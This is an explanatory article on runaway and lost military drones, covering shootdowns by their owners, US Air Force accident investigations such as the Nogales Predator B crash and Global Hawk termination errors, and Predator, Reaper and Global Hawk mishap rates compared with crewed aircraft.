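The evidence that Russia had lost control of the drone is weaker than the evidence that Russia destroyed it. RBC-Ukraine reported that pro-war Russian channels claimed an operator had lost control during a failed test. The UK Ministry of Defence judged it likely that Russia had lost control and destroyed the aircraft to avoid its capture, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s stealth drone program suffers major setback due to costly friendly fire*. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) treats the uncontrolled flight as a fact. Jennings was more careful in *Shootdown reveals Russian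 ‘stealth drone' operating over Ukraine*, noting that Russian outlets had quoted only unnamed officials and that the video did not establish whether the fighter was an Su-57, as many had assumed.

The website Defence Blog claimed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims*, that the Su-57 and the S-70 had taken off together on a test from Akhtubinsk, about 600 km from the front. If so, the fighter's pilot knew what he was shooting at, which makes a mistake unlikely. It would also explain why the fighter was within missile range of a drone that had only just strayed over the front.

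### Target drones

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Hellcat, a Second World War fighter converted into a radio-controlled target, from Point Mugu in California for a missile test over the Pacific. It did not respond to its controllers and turned south-east towards Los Angeles, according to a historian named Merlin on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog. Two F-89D Scorpion jets took off from an Air Force base five miles away with orders to shoot it down before it could do harm, according to The X-Hunters, an aviation history site.

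The two jets had no cannon, but each carried two pods of 52 small rockets, for a total of 208. This is consistent with the "more than 200" in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*. All the rockets missed the Hellcat, but they damaged property and set fires that burned more than 1,000 acres (400 hectares). The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in thinly populated desert. These accounts all date from decades later and two share their wording, so they may rest on the work of one researcher. The fault in the Hellcat's radio control remains unknown.

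On 16 November 2013, a BQM-74 target drone, 13 feet (4 metres) long, struck USS Chancellorsville during training off Point Mugu. A team ashore was flying it straight at the ship to test the ship's defences. According to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, the Navy's investigators named a malfunctioning control system as the main cause and human error as a contributing one. USNI News (2014) published their report, dated 28 March 2014. A BQM-74 can fly at more than 800 km/h, and at that speed it covers the last 5 km in about 22 seconds. A fallback that waits half a minute before acting, as many lost-link timers do, would act too late.

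The drone that hit the USS Chancellorsville in 2013 left a three-foot hole and slightly injured two sailors, according to the U.S. Navy's *Chancellorsville Sailors Awarded Medals for Heroism and Bravery Following 2013 Drone Strike* (2015). Navy Times (2015) reported that it also wrecked a computer room and caused more than $30 million in damage. Navy Times also described a similar accident in 1983, when a target drone struck the frigate Antrim and killed a civilian.

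### Two surveillance drones abroad

In December 2017 China protested that an Indian drone had "invaded" its airspace and crashed. Joanna Chiu (2017), in *China says Indian drone 'invaded' its airspace, crashed*, noted that Beijing did not say exactly where or when. India agreed that its drone had crossed the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border, in the Sikkim sector. According to The Hindu, it blamed a technical problem during a training flight inside India and said that its border guards had immediately asked their Chinese counterparts to help find the aircraft. An unnamed Indian official told the press that the link had been lost, restored and lost again. The returning signal may have cancelled the drone's return home, as apparently happened to the Fire Scout, but nobody has said so. The two governments had ended a tense border standoff only months earlier, so each had a reason to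 present the incident in its own favour, but they agree that the drone crossed the line and crashed.

An Irish case is less well supported. StrategyPage's *The Homesick UAV* (2008) reports that an Orbiter, a battery-powered drone weighing 14.3 pounds (6.5 kg), lost its link while Irish peacekeepers were flying it in Chad. It should have returned to its operator, but its memory apparently still held a position in Ireland, so it set off on the 5,000 km journey and came down about 4,800 km short. This would be a clear example of a lost-link profile acting on bad data, but no second source for the wrong home position has come to light, and StrategyPage also gave the wrong location for the 2009 Reaper crash. The figures imply a flight of about 200 km, which is long for such a small battery-powered aircraft.

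In a parliamentary exchange recorded in the Oireachtas' *Defence Forces Equipment* (2013), a deputy said that an Irish Army drone had vanished in Africa in 2008 after a technical error. The defence minister did not dispute this and replied that "No further UAV is missing".

Where the type of failure is public at all, it is usually a lost link.

| Aircraft, place and date | What it should have done | What reportedly failed | What happened | Who says so |
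|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy Hellcat target, California, August 1956 | Fly to a target area over the Pacific | Response to radio commands | Flew towards Los Angeles; jets missed it; crashed in desert | U.S. Naval Institute, Los Angeles Times |
| Irish Orbiter, Chad, 2008 | Return to its operator | Link, and perhaps the stored home position | Disappeared | Oireachtas for the loss; only StrategyPage for the home position |
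| US Navy BQM-74 target, off California, November 2013 | Simulate an attack on a ship | Control system, with human error | Hit the ship; two slight injuries | USNI News, NBC San Diego |
| US Army Shadow, Arizona, January 2017 | Circle at a holding point, then descend by parachute | Link; the rest is unexplained | Flew about 1,000 km into a tree in Colorado | Associated Press, DSIAC |
| Indian surveillance drone, Sikkim border, reported December 2017 | Train inside India | Link, after a "technical problem" | Crossed the de facto border and crashed | The Hindu, Chiu |
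| Ukrainian TB2, Kyiv, May 2023 | Make a scheduled flight | Unknown; officials suspected a malfunction | Ukrainian forces shot it down | Ukrainska Pravda, Espreso |
| Russian S-70, eastern Ukraine, October 2024 | Probably fly a test with a fighter | Probably the operator's control | A Russian fighter shot it down | The War Zone, Euromaidan Press |

### Why owners shoot down their own drones

The usual reason for shooting down a runaway drone is to protect people on the ground. In 1956 the Navy feared that the Hellcat would run out of fuel and crash in a densely populated part of Los Angeles, according to *The Battle of Palmdale*. Ukraine gave a similar but vaguer reason in 2023. Kyiv has roughly 3,500 residents per square kilometre, and the countryside around it has roughly 60. If a falling TB2 endangers everyone within an area of 200 square metres, it would endanger an average of 0.7 people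 in the city and about 0.01 outside it, ignoring any shelter from buildings.

Shooting down a drone reduces that danger only if the wreck falls somewhere emptier than the drone otherwise would have. In Kyiv it probably did not. Ukrinform's *Air Force tells what drone Ukrainian forces shot down over Kyiv* linked to news of a fire that drone debris, perhaps from this aircraft, had caused in the city's Pecherskyi district. A drone flying at random would also have been more likely to leave the city than to fall in it. The case for firing is stronger if the aircraft was circling, carrying weapons or distracting the air defences, but the Air Force has not said whether it was doing any of these. At Palmdale the rockets did more damage than the drone, although nobody could have known that the drone would come down in the desert.

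An owner may also destroy a runaway drone to keep it from crossing a border. The 2009 Reaper was armed and close to leaving Afghanistan. Even an unarmed drone can cause a diplomatic dispute if it crosses, as the protest over the Indian drone shows. A stray drone can also cause physical damage, as when a Tu-141, a Soviet-built reconnaissance drone, crashed in Zagreb in 2022.

The third reason is secrecy, which is the most likely one for the S-70. If an aircraft lands or glides down in enemy territory, the enemy can study its radar-absorbing skin, its electronics and perhaps its software. A missile destroys only some of that. According to The War Zone, Ukrainian forces removed large, relatively intact pieces of the S-70, so Russia lost a rare prototype without keeping it out of Ukrainian hands. Debris also damaged several homes, though nobody was hurt. Shooting the drone down over Russian-held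 ground would have protected its secrets better, but its operators may still have hoped to recover it then.

Shooting down a runaway drone requires its owner to know where it is and have a weapon that can reach it. The Army could not have shot down the Shadow, because it thought the aircraft was already in pieces near Fort Huachuca.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These seven cases in nearly seventy years make runaway drones look rarer and more dramatic than they are. They ended over a city, across a border, in the side of a ship or in front of a hiker, where the press was more likely to hear of them. Suppose that 100 drones run away, 5 of them over a city or border and 95 over sea, desert or a firing range. If the press learns of all 5 and of one in ten of the others, it will count 14 or 15. That count is too low by a factor of about seven, and about a third of the counted cases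 involve a city or border, when the true share is one in twenty.

The Shadow case shows how easily a runaway can go unrecognized. If the hiker had not found the aircraft, the Army would still believe it had crashed locally, and the loss would look like an ordinary training accident. In a war, a runaway that falls on enemy ground looks as if the enemy shot it down, as the S-70 did until films and wreckage showed otherwise.

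Lists of crashes have the same gaps. Drone Wars UK describes its list of large military drone crashes since 2007 as "almost certainly not complete". The list, last updated in June 2024, includes the Indian drone, which it identifies as an Israeli-made Heron, and the TB2 shot down over Kyiv. It omits the Shadow, although that drone is heavy enough to be included. At least 23 entries from 2009 onwards give a lost link as the cause, but only one of those dates from after 2017. This does not necessarily mean that links have improved, because seventeen of the 23 come from US Air Force investigations or from records that the Washington Post obtained under freedom-of-information law, whereas most recent entries rest on press reports or social media, which seldom give a cause. Drone Wars UK's *Military drone crash update* (2022) adds that other large drones had very probably crashed in Ukraine without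 being recorded.

Open flight-tracking data reveals some incidents that owners do not disclose, but it cannot show for certain what happened. UK Defence Journal reported, without confirmation from the US military, that an American MQ-4C Triton, a large naval surveillance drone, had declared an emergency and dropped from 52,000 feet (about 16,000 metres) over the Gulf. A crew in full control could produce the same track by descending quickly after a fault.

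Calculating a rate of runaways would require the number of hours flown as well as a complete list of incidents. Nobody outside the armed forces concerned knows the hours flown by Ukraine's TB2s, India's Herons or Russia's experimental drones.

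## What accident investigations found

After a serious accident, the US Air Force appoints an accident investigation board, whose public report is usually much more detailed than a press statement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does similar work for civil aircraft, including one close relative of the Reaper. In many of these cases, investigators found that another fault had caused the control link to fail. When the evidence was lost with the aircraft, they could often say little more than that the link had failed.

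### How a board works

A Reaper crashed in Afghanistan on 18 May 2015. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the service appointed a lieutenant colonel to lead the inquiry in February 2016, more than eight months later. A legal adviser, a recorder, a pilot and a maintenance specialist assisted her, and the board finished in 17 days. The Air Force has used this smaller type of board, called an abbreviated board, for several drone losses.

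The accident investigation board had to inquire into the facts, write a public report and preserve evidence for lawsuits, claims and disciplinary action. The report gives the facts first, citing an exhibit for almost every statement, and ends with a separate section for the board president's opinion about the cause. A separate safety investigation looks for ways to prevent a repeat. The Air Force largely keeps that investigation's conclusions to itself, so the public often learns why a drone crashed but not what the Air Force changed.

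In the 2015 crash, for example, the board had to reach its conclusions without the wreck. The Reaper was carrying four missiles at 26,000 feet (7,900 metres) when clouds rose around it. It had no weather radar, and its crew in Florida could see its surroundings only through a camera with a narrow view. It entered a cloud at 11:44 universal time. At 11:55 it stopped responding to the pilot, rolled into a steep left turn and fell for about four minutes until the connection ended at roughly 5,000 feet.

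Nobody recovered the wreck, but the return link had worked on and off during the fall. The data showed that memory had failed in the unit that receives and routes commands. At the same moment, the network that carries those commands to the wings had failed at many points. The video also contained a white flash at 11:55:22. General Atomics found the pattern consistent with earlier known or suspected lightning strikes on Predators and Reapers. The board president concluded that lightning had hit the aircraft or passed close to it.

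The conclusion that lightning was the cause is fairly strong. The aircraft had also met turbulence and light icing, but neither was likely to disable separate electronic units at the same instant. General Atomics had an interest in the finding, but it was unflattering to the company because the Reaper has no lightning protection.

### Aircraft that disappeared after losing their link

Two Predators were lost 23 days apart in the spring of 2009, and in both cases the return link failed. The first, lost on 20 April, was carrying a Hellfire missile. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009), searchers recovered the wreckage the next day, downwind of the last reported position. The board president blamed a catastrophic electrical system failure, most likely caused by a short circuit on the 28-volt power lines. The wreckage was too damaged to show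 where the short circuit occurred. A complete electrical failure would explain both the lost link and why the aircraft did not fly home, since the computer that steers the emergency route also needs power.

The second Predator was lost on 13 May and never found. Its investigator ruled out weather, crew and maintenance, and Air Combat Command also ruled out icing and fuel starvation. Investigators can check all of these, at least largely, from records on the ground. They cannot use those records to check for a short circuit like the one that destroyed the first Predator, so that cause remained possible for the second. Two such failures in 23 days might have pointed to a wiring problem across the fleet, but nobody could tell without the second wreck.

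Investigators had even less evidence about the Predator that disappeared on 4 September 2017. It was about 16 hours into its mission at 13,000 feet (4,000 metres) when a new crew took over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*. About a minute later the crew lost the video and the command link. They asked radar stations and a fighter crew to look for the aircraft near its last position and along its emergency route, but nobody found it. Specialists examined the data logs and saw no fault in the cockpit or the aircraft before the link broke.

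Aviation Today quotes the official cause as "a lost link event followed by an inability to reestablish link for unknown reasons". This describes what the crew saw but doesn't explain the loss. A working Predator should fly home when it loses its link, so either something else failed on board or the emergency route was wrong. An enemy missile would also produce normal data followed by silence, though neither account mentions one.

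The timing of the crew change is only weak evidence that it contributed to the loss. The squadron in the 2015 case changed crews about every three hours. If that was typical, one in 180 random failures would occur within a minute after a crew change. Among a hundred losses unrelated to crew changes, the chance of at least one occurring within that minute is about 43 per cent.

On 20 August 2011 a crew in California lost all contact with an EQ-4B over Afghanistan. The EQ-4B is a communications-relay version of the Global Hawk, a large jet-powered drone that flies a stored route at very high altitude. *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that radar showed the aircraft flying on until normal turbulence upset it and it fell from 51,000 feet (15,500 metres). Air at that height is so thin that there is little margin between flying too slowly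 and too fast, and the autopilot must correct the aircraft constantly. A working autopilot can cope with normal turbulence, so part of the control system had probably failed before the fall, and the same fault may have cut the links. The investigation board could not determine a clear cause.

### Flight termination as a hazard in itself

Test ranges need a way to end a flight when everything else has failed, so test aircraft often carry a separate receiver that acts on a simple termination signal. A mistaken signal can destroy a working aircraft, as happened to a $45 million Global Hawk in California on 29 March 1999.

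The Global Hawk took off from Edwards Air Force Base and crashed 20 minutes later, according to the Associated Press (1999). Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* reports that the drone was at 41,000 feet (12,500 metres) over the China Lake range when it received a termination command. The command came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where a team preparing for a later Global Hawk flight was testing it. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, the drone rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour (640 km/h) beside its F-16 escort and dived into the desert. It had also shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for the dive.

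RAND's history of the test programme, *Innovative Development*, concludes that the drone "responded exactly as designed". It carried out a valid command sent by people who did not know it was in the air. The cause of the dive is among the most firmly established in these cases because the dive coincided with the Nellis test.

The accident could not have happened if the drone had been flying much lower. Guy Norris reported in Flight International in October 1999 that the signal came from more than 250 km away. An aircraft at 12,500 metres has a radio horizon of about 400 km, but below about 4,800 metres the curve of the Earth would have blocked the signal from Nellis. Flight International later reported that the Air Force required frequency coordination only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in separate ones.

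Accounts differ on why the receiver accepted the signal. According to Norris, the system used three tones. Losing the first would send the aircraft home to land, the second armed the termination system, and the third kept the armed system from acting. He reported that a banking turn had briefly cut off the protective signal. The Associated Press reported that the aircraft had flown too high to receive the Edwards signal and picked up the next strongest. Flight International, writing after the investigation, said that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. If so, the aircraft could not have lost a protective signal from Edwards, though another station may have been sending one.

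Responsibility is also disputed. An Air Force major told the Associated Press that the circumstances were unusual and nobody was to blame. According to the RAND history, however, the incident report stated that Ryan, the manufacturer, had not followed notification procedures when it rescheduled a flight aborted three days earlier. Some participants replied that Ryan had notified the right office, but the person who normally coordinated frequencies was on leave.

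The Air Force changed its frequency procedures and the Global Hawk's termination method. NASA's *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* lists the accident as one reason for starting a programme for an encrypted termination system, along with the accidental termination of a rocket, the Strategic Target System. Encryption prevents an outsider from imitating a termination command, but it would have saved the Global Hawk only if each aircraft had its own key, because the team at Nellis was testing a genuine Global Hawk command.

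The Global Hawk programme made 58 flights through the end of its demonstration phase in July 2000. In that time, the termination system destroyed one healthy aircraft, and the RAND history describes no runaway that the system had to stop. Fifty-eight flights are too few to judge a system meant to protect people on the ground from a rare event. Still, every flight carries the risk of accidental termination, while the system helps only when an aircraft runs away. A mistaken command can also come from the aircraft's own crew, as when a Fire Scout headset reportedly set off a self-destruct mechanism.

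### Wrong plans and false data

On 6 December 1999 another Global Hawk landed safely at Edwards, stopped, and then accelerated off the runway. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that it had received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots (287 km/h), and puts the damage at $5.3 million. Liang (2000), in *Air Force: Software Glitch Caused Global Hawk UAV Mishap*, describes the cause as a software glitch. The RAND history describes a planning failure, and its account of the sequence is more convincing:

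1. The avionics bay developed a temperature problem, and the crew ordered an early return. This put the aircraft into a contingency plan.
2. Because of other air traffic at Edwards, it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing.
3. Nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan. They made the aircraft speed up and turn right, as it would after take-off.
4. It ran into the desert and buried its nose in the sand.

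The software carried out the plan correctly, but the plan had a fault in a part that the aircraft would use only if two things went wrong on one flight. A plan with ten points where the aircraft may turn back and three ways to land from each, for example, has 30 possible endings, and a normal flight tests none of them. The Fire Scout's lost-link routine had a similar weakness.

The board also listed a heavy workload, slow planning methods and a shortage of trained staff as contributing factors. Air Force operators on the programme said afterwards that they had expected a planning breakdown. The Air Force stopped all Global Hawk test flights until March 2000, changed how it validated mission plans and moved responsibility for the tests from Ryan to its own flight test centre.

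Omissions in a flight plan can also cause trouble. Global Hawk pilots choose among waypoints that planners coded weeks before the flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Global Hawk that glided towards Rota, Spain, for almost an hour before it crashed. The waypoints limited where its pilot could send it. In 2015 a wing commander had asked for complete control and communications coverage on such flights, but the squadron did not follow that guidance. Air Combat Command found that similar flights had gone ahead with known gaps in coverage that it considered acceptable.

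On 21 June 2017 an RQ-4B Global Hawk on a ferry flight began to break up near Lone Pine, California, about 49 minutes after take-off, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*. Air Force Times' *Faulty nav data caused drone to enter fatal dive break apart* (2018) reports that the contractor crew had switched off two of the aircraft's four navigation units after take-off, which was standard procedure. One of the remaining two then began producing false data, which the aircraft did not detect, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down and dived.

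Military.com's *False Navigation Data Caused Global Hawk to Nosedive, Break Apart* (2018) reports that the aircraft stayed at full throttle during the dive. After roughly 20 seconds it regained control of its roll, but its speed kept rising. The crew lost the link, received one more packet of data that showed the dive, and lost the link again. The dive had caused the link to fail, though to the crew it might have looked like a lost-link event.

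The board president, Colonel Jeremy Thiel, named the faulty unit as the cause and the decision to switch off the other two as a contributing factor. Switching them off mattered because the computer finds faults by comparing units. With three or more independent units, it can reject the one that disagrees. With two, it can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty unit, and on this flight it did not detect the disagreement. A faulty unit, like false satellite signals from an enemy, can send a drone astray even when its link is healthy and its program is correct.

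### Broken parts

Some drones crash while their crews still have control. A Predator over Afghanistan lost its engine because a single ignition-cable failure disabled both of its ignition circuits, which should have backed each other up, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. The Ohio crew could not restart the engine or glide back to base, so they terminated the flight by deliberately crashing the aircraft on a mountainside they knew was uninhabited. The aircraft and its missile survived mostly intact. An Army team removed the sensitive parts and destroyed the rest.

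On the evening of 16 December 2024, a Reaper flying over the Mediterranean suddenly slowed and began to descend. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) summarises the accident investigation board's report, which the Air Force published in July 2025. Engine data showed parts turning at two different speeds, which investigators said can happen only when the propeller has separated from the engine. The crew worked through checklists for 16 minutes, found signs of metal in the oil, shut down the engine and ditched the aircraft in the sea.

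Investigators traced the separation to a splined coupling, a joint in which teeth on one shaft lock into grooves on another. They could not establish why the coupling failed because the Air Force did not recover the aircraft. General Atomics thought the most likely cause was a ring in the gearbox with a "history of excessive wear and failure". Maintainers were due to replace the ring after about 1,500 flight hours, but it may have worn out sooner.

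In August 2026 the Air Force released a report on a Reaper that had lost power in the Middle East a year earlier. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that the crew flew it for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing. Portal Obronny's *USA zniszczyły drona MQ-9 Reaper*, a Polish account of the same report, says the probable cause was a wire in the fuel system that rubbed against other parts until it short-circuited and shut the system down. The crew, in South Dakota, tried twice to restart the engine. The landing damaged the undercarriage, and US forces removed sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest of the aircraft at the site.

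This was the aircraft's first mission after an engine change. Air Force rules require a check flight after an engine change on most crewed aircraft but not on the Reaper, and this aircraft did not have one. The board president found no evidence that the maintenance procedures had played a part, but that does not rule them out. A wire can start to rub because someone routed it badly or because it worked loose over many hours. Examining the wire and its fastenings might have shown which had happened, but the destruction of the wreck probably made that impossible. A check flight near base would not have prevented the short circuit, but the fault might have appeared then, within reach of a runway.

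### Crew errors over a working link

The Predator B that crashed near Nogales in 2006 belonged to a civilian agency, US Customs and Border Protection, but it was the type that the Air Force flies as the Reaper. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) sets out the sequence:

1. Shortly after 3:00 a.m. the pilot's console froze, and he decided to move control to the second console, where a border agent had been operating the camera.
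2. The two consoles have identical levers, but what each lever does depends on who is using the console. On the camera operator's console, one of them adjusts the camera's iris and normally sits in the middle. On the pilot's console, the middle position cuts off the engine's fuel.
3. The checklist told the pilot to match the levers before the switch. He was in a hurry and did not use it, so the engine stopped as soon as the second console took over.
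4. The aircraft went onto battery power and switched off equipment to save electricity, including the backup satellite link. The automatic ignition system depended on that link and could not work without it.
5. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The crew shut off the ground transmitter to start the lost-link profile, which began with a climb to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres).
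6. Without an engine the aircraft could not climb. It sank out of radio range while an instructor, who had just come in, noticed that the levers were in the wrong position.

Cutting the link was a reasonable response to a frozen console, but here it removed the crew's only remaining way to turn the fuel back on. They would have had some time to do so, since the transponder, which also lost power after the engine stopped, cut out at about 3:33 and the aircraft hit the ground at about 3:50. It crashed less than 100 yards (91 metres) from a house.

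Several earlier decisions had made the error more likely. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, which has no such lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. His records showed no specific training in switching consoles. The agency had approved him to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp. The engine-failure alarm used the same tone as every other warning, and a technician who heard it thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The consoles had also frozen nine times in the previous three months, according to the NTSB letter, and no one had found out why.

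Air traffic controllers expected the aircraft to fly home and never issued a missing-aircraft alert, although they did not know where it was for nearly three hours. The manager of their centre later said he had not considered the crash an aircraft accident because nobody boards a drone. The formal definition at the time did require someone to be on board.

The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists 22 recommendations, 17 of them to the border agency. They include protection against accidental engine shutdowns, distinct warnings ranked by urgency, power for the controls after an engine failure, and a way to restart the engine during a lost-link profile. Another concerns the profile's route, whose waypoints a contractor had chosen from an internet satellite-image site. Some of the images were one to three years old, and nobody had used another method to check that the waypoints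 avoided populated areas. The route mattered because the Predator B could not land without a link and would eventually crash somewhere along it.

The cause of the Nogales crash is well established because investigators had the wreck, the computer logs and the people involved. But their recommendations went to the border agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, not to the Air Force, whose crews faced similar hazards. On 3 August 2006, just over three months after Nogales, a contractor pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada tried to raise a Predator's landing gear, pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. In March 2016, almost ten years after Nogales, a Predator crew lost its aircraft because of nearly the same mismatch of levers.

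On 3 September 2023, a Reaper circled over water until its fuel ran out. The crew's errors came before the satellite link failed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a starter-generator powers equipment such as the satellite link, and a separate alternator powers the avionics that keep the aircraft flying. If the starter-generator fails, batteries keep the link running for a while, which gives the crew time to set an emergency mission.

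The pilot correctly identified a starter-generator failure on the way back to base in Africa, but he made mistakes in the checklist and calculated the remaining flight time as if both power sources had failed. His supervisor added to the confusion by suggesting a generator reset, a step reserved as a last resort for saving the aircraft. The crew decided to crash-land at a forward base, but the supervisor told the pilot to climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and reduced its chances of reaching the base. They then chose to put the $26.1 million aircraft in the sea near an American ship and left it circling, but the battery ran out before they could bring it down.

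The aircraft then stayed up for more than two hours, which supports the board's conclusion that it was recoverable. It was flying on its alternator, and the crew could have sent it the route home until the battery failed. The board put most of the blame on the pilot and the supervisor. It also described the pilot's weaknesses in training, including slow reactions to emergencies, for which he had to repeat part of the course. The Air Force did not recover most of the wreckage, but this mattered less than in the other cases because the decisive errors happened in Ohio.

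### What disappeared with the aircraft

When investigators had no wreck, their results depended mainly on whether the return link kept working after the fault began.

| Loss | Evidence from the aircraft | Stated cause | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, 20 April 2009 | Badly damaged wreck | Electrical failure, most likely a short circuit | Where it happened |
| Predator, 13 May 2009 | No wreck | None | What failed on board |
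| Global Hawk, 20 August 2011 | Radar track after the link broke | None | Why it lost its links and then fell |
| Reaper, 18 May 2015 | Intermittent data during the fall; no wreck | Lightning | Whether it struck the aircraft or passed close by |
| Predator, 4 September 2017 | Normal data until the link broke; no wreck | Lost link, reasons unknown | Why the link broke and why the aircraft did not return |
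| Reaper, 16 December 2024 | Engine data during the descent; no wreck | Failed coupling | Why the coupling failed |
| Reaper, August 2025 | Sensitive equipment; remains destroyed on site | Probably a chafed wire | Why the wire chafed |

Investigators had no wreck from the 2015 and 2024 crashes, but they could work out what had broken from the data the aircraft sent as they fell. The data from the Predator lost in September 2017 stopped while everything still looked normal. An onboard recorder would keep running after the link failed, as long as it had power, but it would have to be found to be useful, and searchers never found that Predator or the one that disappeared in May 2009. A small beacon with its own battery might have helped more, because it could have led them to the wreck.

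Investigators can also lack evidence from the ground. At Nogales, nobody recorded the conversations in the control station or the telephone calls that followed the loss of contact, and the NTSB said this hampered its work. The pilot told investigators he had decided to cut the link, but the technician said he had told the pilot to do it and had switched off the circuit breaker himself.

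## Crash and mishap rates of the US Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk fleets

The Air Force Safety Center publishes the number of accidents and flight hours for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk in each fiscal year (October to September). Both figures are needed to work out how often the drones crash and whether they crash less than they used to. The usual measure is the mishap rate, the number of Class A mishaps (the most serious class) per 100,000 flight hours.

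In fiscal 2009 the Reaper fleet had 4 Class A mishaps in 25,391 flight hours, a rate of 15.75 per 100,000 hours. The Air Force's overall rate that year was 0.80, its lowest in ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*.

The overall rate is based on 17 Class A mishaps, with eight aircraft destroyed in the whole year. A separate count in Air & Space Forces Magazine shows nine Predators lost in Afghanistan and Iraq between about October 2008 and June 2009. The overall rate therefore almost certainly leaves out drones, which makes it a fair stand-in for crewed aircraft. On that basis, the Reaper's rate was about twenty times that of crewed aircraft.

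### How the rates fell

The Predator had a poor record from the start. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that it had 13.7 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over its first dozen years. In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane that is notoriously hard to land.

The fleet then grew quickly. Predators flew about 79,000 hours in fiscal 2007 and 239,000 in fiscal 2011, when only the C-17 transport flew more, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. The rate fell to about 6.6, then averaged 4.79 over roughly the five years before the Post's report.

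The Reaper's rate fell further, averaging 3.17 per 100,000 hours over the same five years. Air Force Times (2018) reported that the fleet flew a record 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017 with four Class A mishaps, which gives a rate of 1.37. The Safety Center's later table lists six mishaps for that year, so the rate was about 2.05. The fall since 2009 is still far too large to be luck, since the 2009 rate would have produced 46 mishaps in 292,000 hours.

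The Global Hawk's accident rate is harder to follow because the fleet is so small. Its first two serious accidents, both in 1999, came within the first 58 flights. Even if every one of those flights had lasted 35 hours, about the aircraft's maximum endurance, the total would have been 2,030 hours and the rate nearly 100 accidents per 100,000 flight hours. Excluding the second accident, which happened on the ground after landing, halves that rate. Air Force Times reported that the Global Hawk's rate had also dropped sharply and levelled out by 2018, but a small fleet's rate can vary widely from year to year. In a year with 20,000 flight hours, a single crash raises the rate from zero to 5.

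Air Force officials credited the improvement to redesigned systems and more experienced crews. Both explanations are plausible, because the accident reports describe faults and mistakes of the kind that redesign and training can remove. The tables don't show how much each contributed, because flight hours, equipment and crew experience all changed together.

### Comparison with crewed aircraft

Drones have had the higher rate in every period for which both figures are available.

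| Period | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s and early 2000s | Predator, first dozen years: 13.7 | Air Force, fiscal 1993–2002: 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Fiscal 2009 | Reaper: 15.75 | Air Force: 0.80 |
| Five years to about 2014 | Predator: 4.79; Reaper: 3.17 | F-16: 1.96; F-15: 1.47 |
| Fiscal 2023 | All Air Force drones: 3.40 | All Air Force: 1.18 |

The range for crewed aircraft in the first row comes from Air Force Safety (2003), a ten-year safety analysis, and covers the separate rates for the active force, the Reserve and the National Guard.

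Officers have objected to such comparisons. When the Predator's rate was about 6.6, a commander named Montgomery told reporters it was "unfair" to see that rate as high. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he argued that people noticed more crashes because his Predators were flying about ten times as many hours as a deployed F-16 wing. That is a good reason not to compare crash counts, but a rate per hour already accounts for hours flown. His better argument was that the Predator's rate was falling faster than the F-16's had when that fighter was new, and a young fleet should arguably be compared with other young fleets.

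In 2011 the Air Force's drones had 13 Class A mishaps, a rate of 3.8. Greg Grigson, a Safety Center analyst, described this rate as "currently lower" than the F-16's. The F-16 averaged 1.96 over roughly the same period, so the claim cannot be right unless he meant the F-16 at a similar stage of its life, as he may have.

Mishap rates per flight hour also favor drones, because take-offs and landings are risky and a drone makes few of them per hour. If a Reaper flight lasts 16 hours and an F-16 flight an hour and a half, the rates in the table imply a serious mishap about once in 2,000 flights for the Reaper and once in 34,000 for the F-16. The Reaper's mishap rate is then 17 times the F-16's per flight, compared with 1.6 times per hour.

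### Few hours and a rising threshold

The early rates are based on very few flight hours. The Reaper had four mishaps in fiscal 2009. One fewer would have cut its rate to 11.8, and one more would have raised it to 19.7. If mishaps occur at random, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 4 to 40 (a 95 per cent interval). It is safe to conclude that the early Reaper crashed much more often than crewed aircraft, but four mishaps are too few to show whether it crashed ten or thirty times as often.

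The definition of a Class A mishap also changed. An accident always counts if it destroys the aircraft or kills or permanently disables someone. Otherwise, it counts only if the damage reaches a cost threshold, which was $1 million in 2009, $2 million in Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on fiscal 2015, and $2.5 million by 2025. Raising the threshold lowers the rate even if flying gets no safer, because some less costly accidents no longer count.

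Only one of the Reaper's four mishaps in fiscal 2009 counts as having destroyed the aircraft. If the other three each cost between $1 million and $2.5 million, only one mishap would count under today's rules, giving a rate of 3.9. This is an extreme assumption, but it means the lower threshold in force in 2009 could account for up to three quarters of that year's rate.

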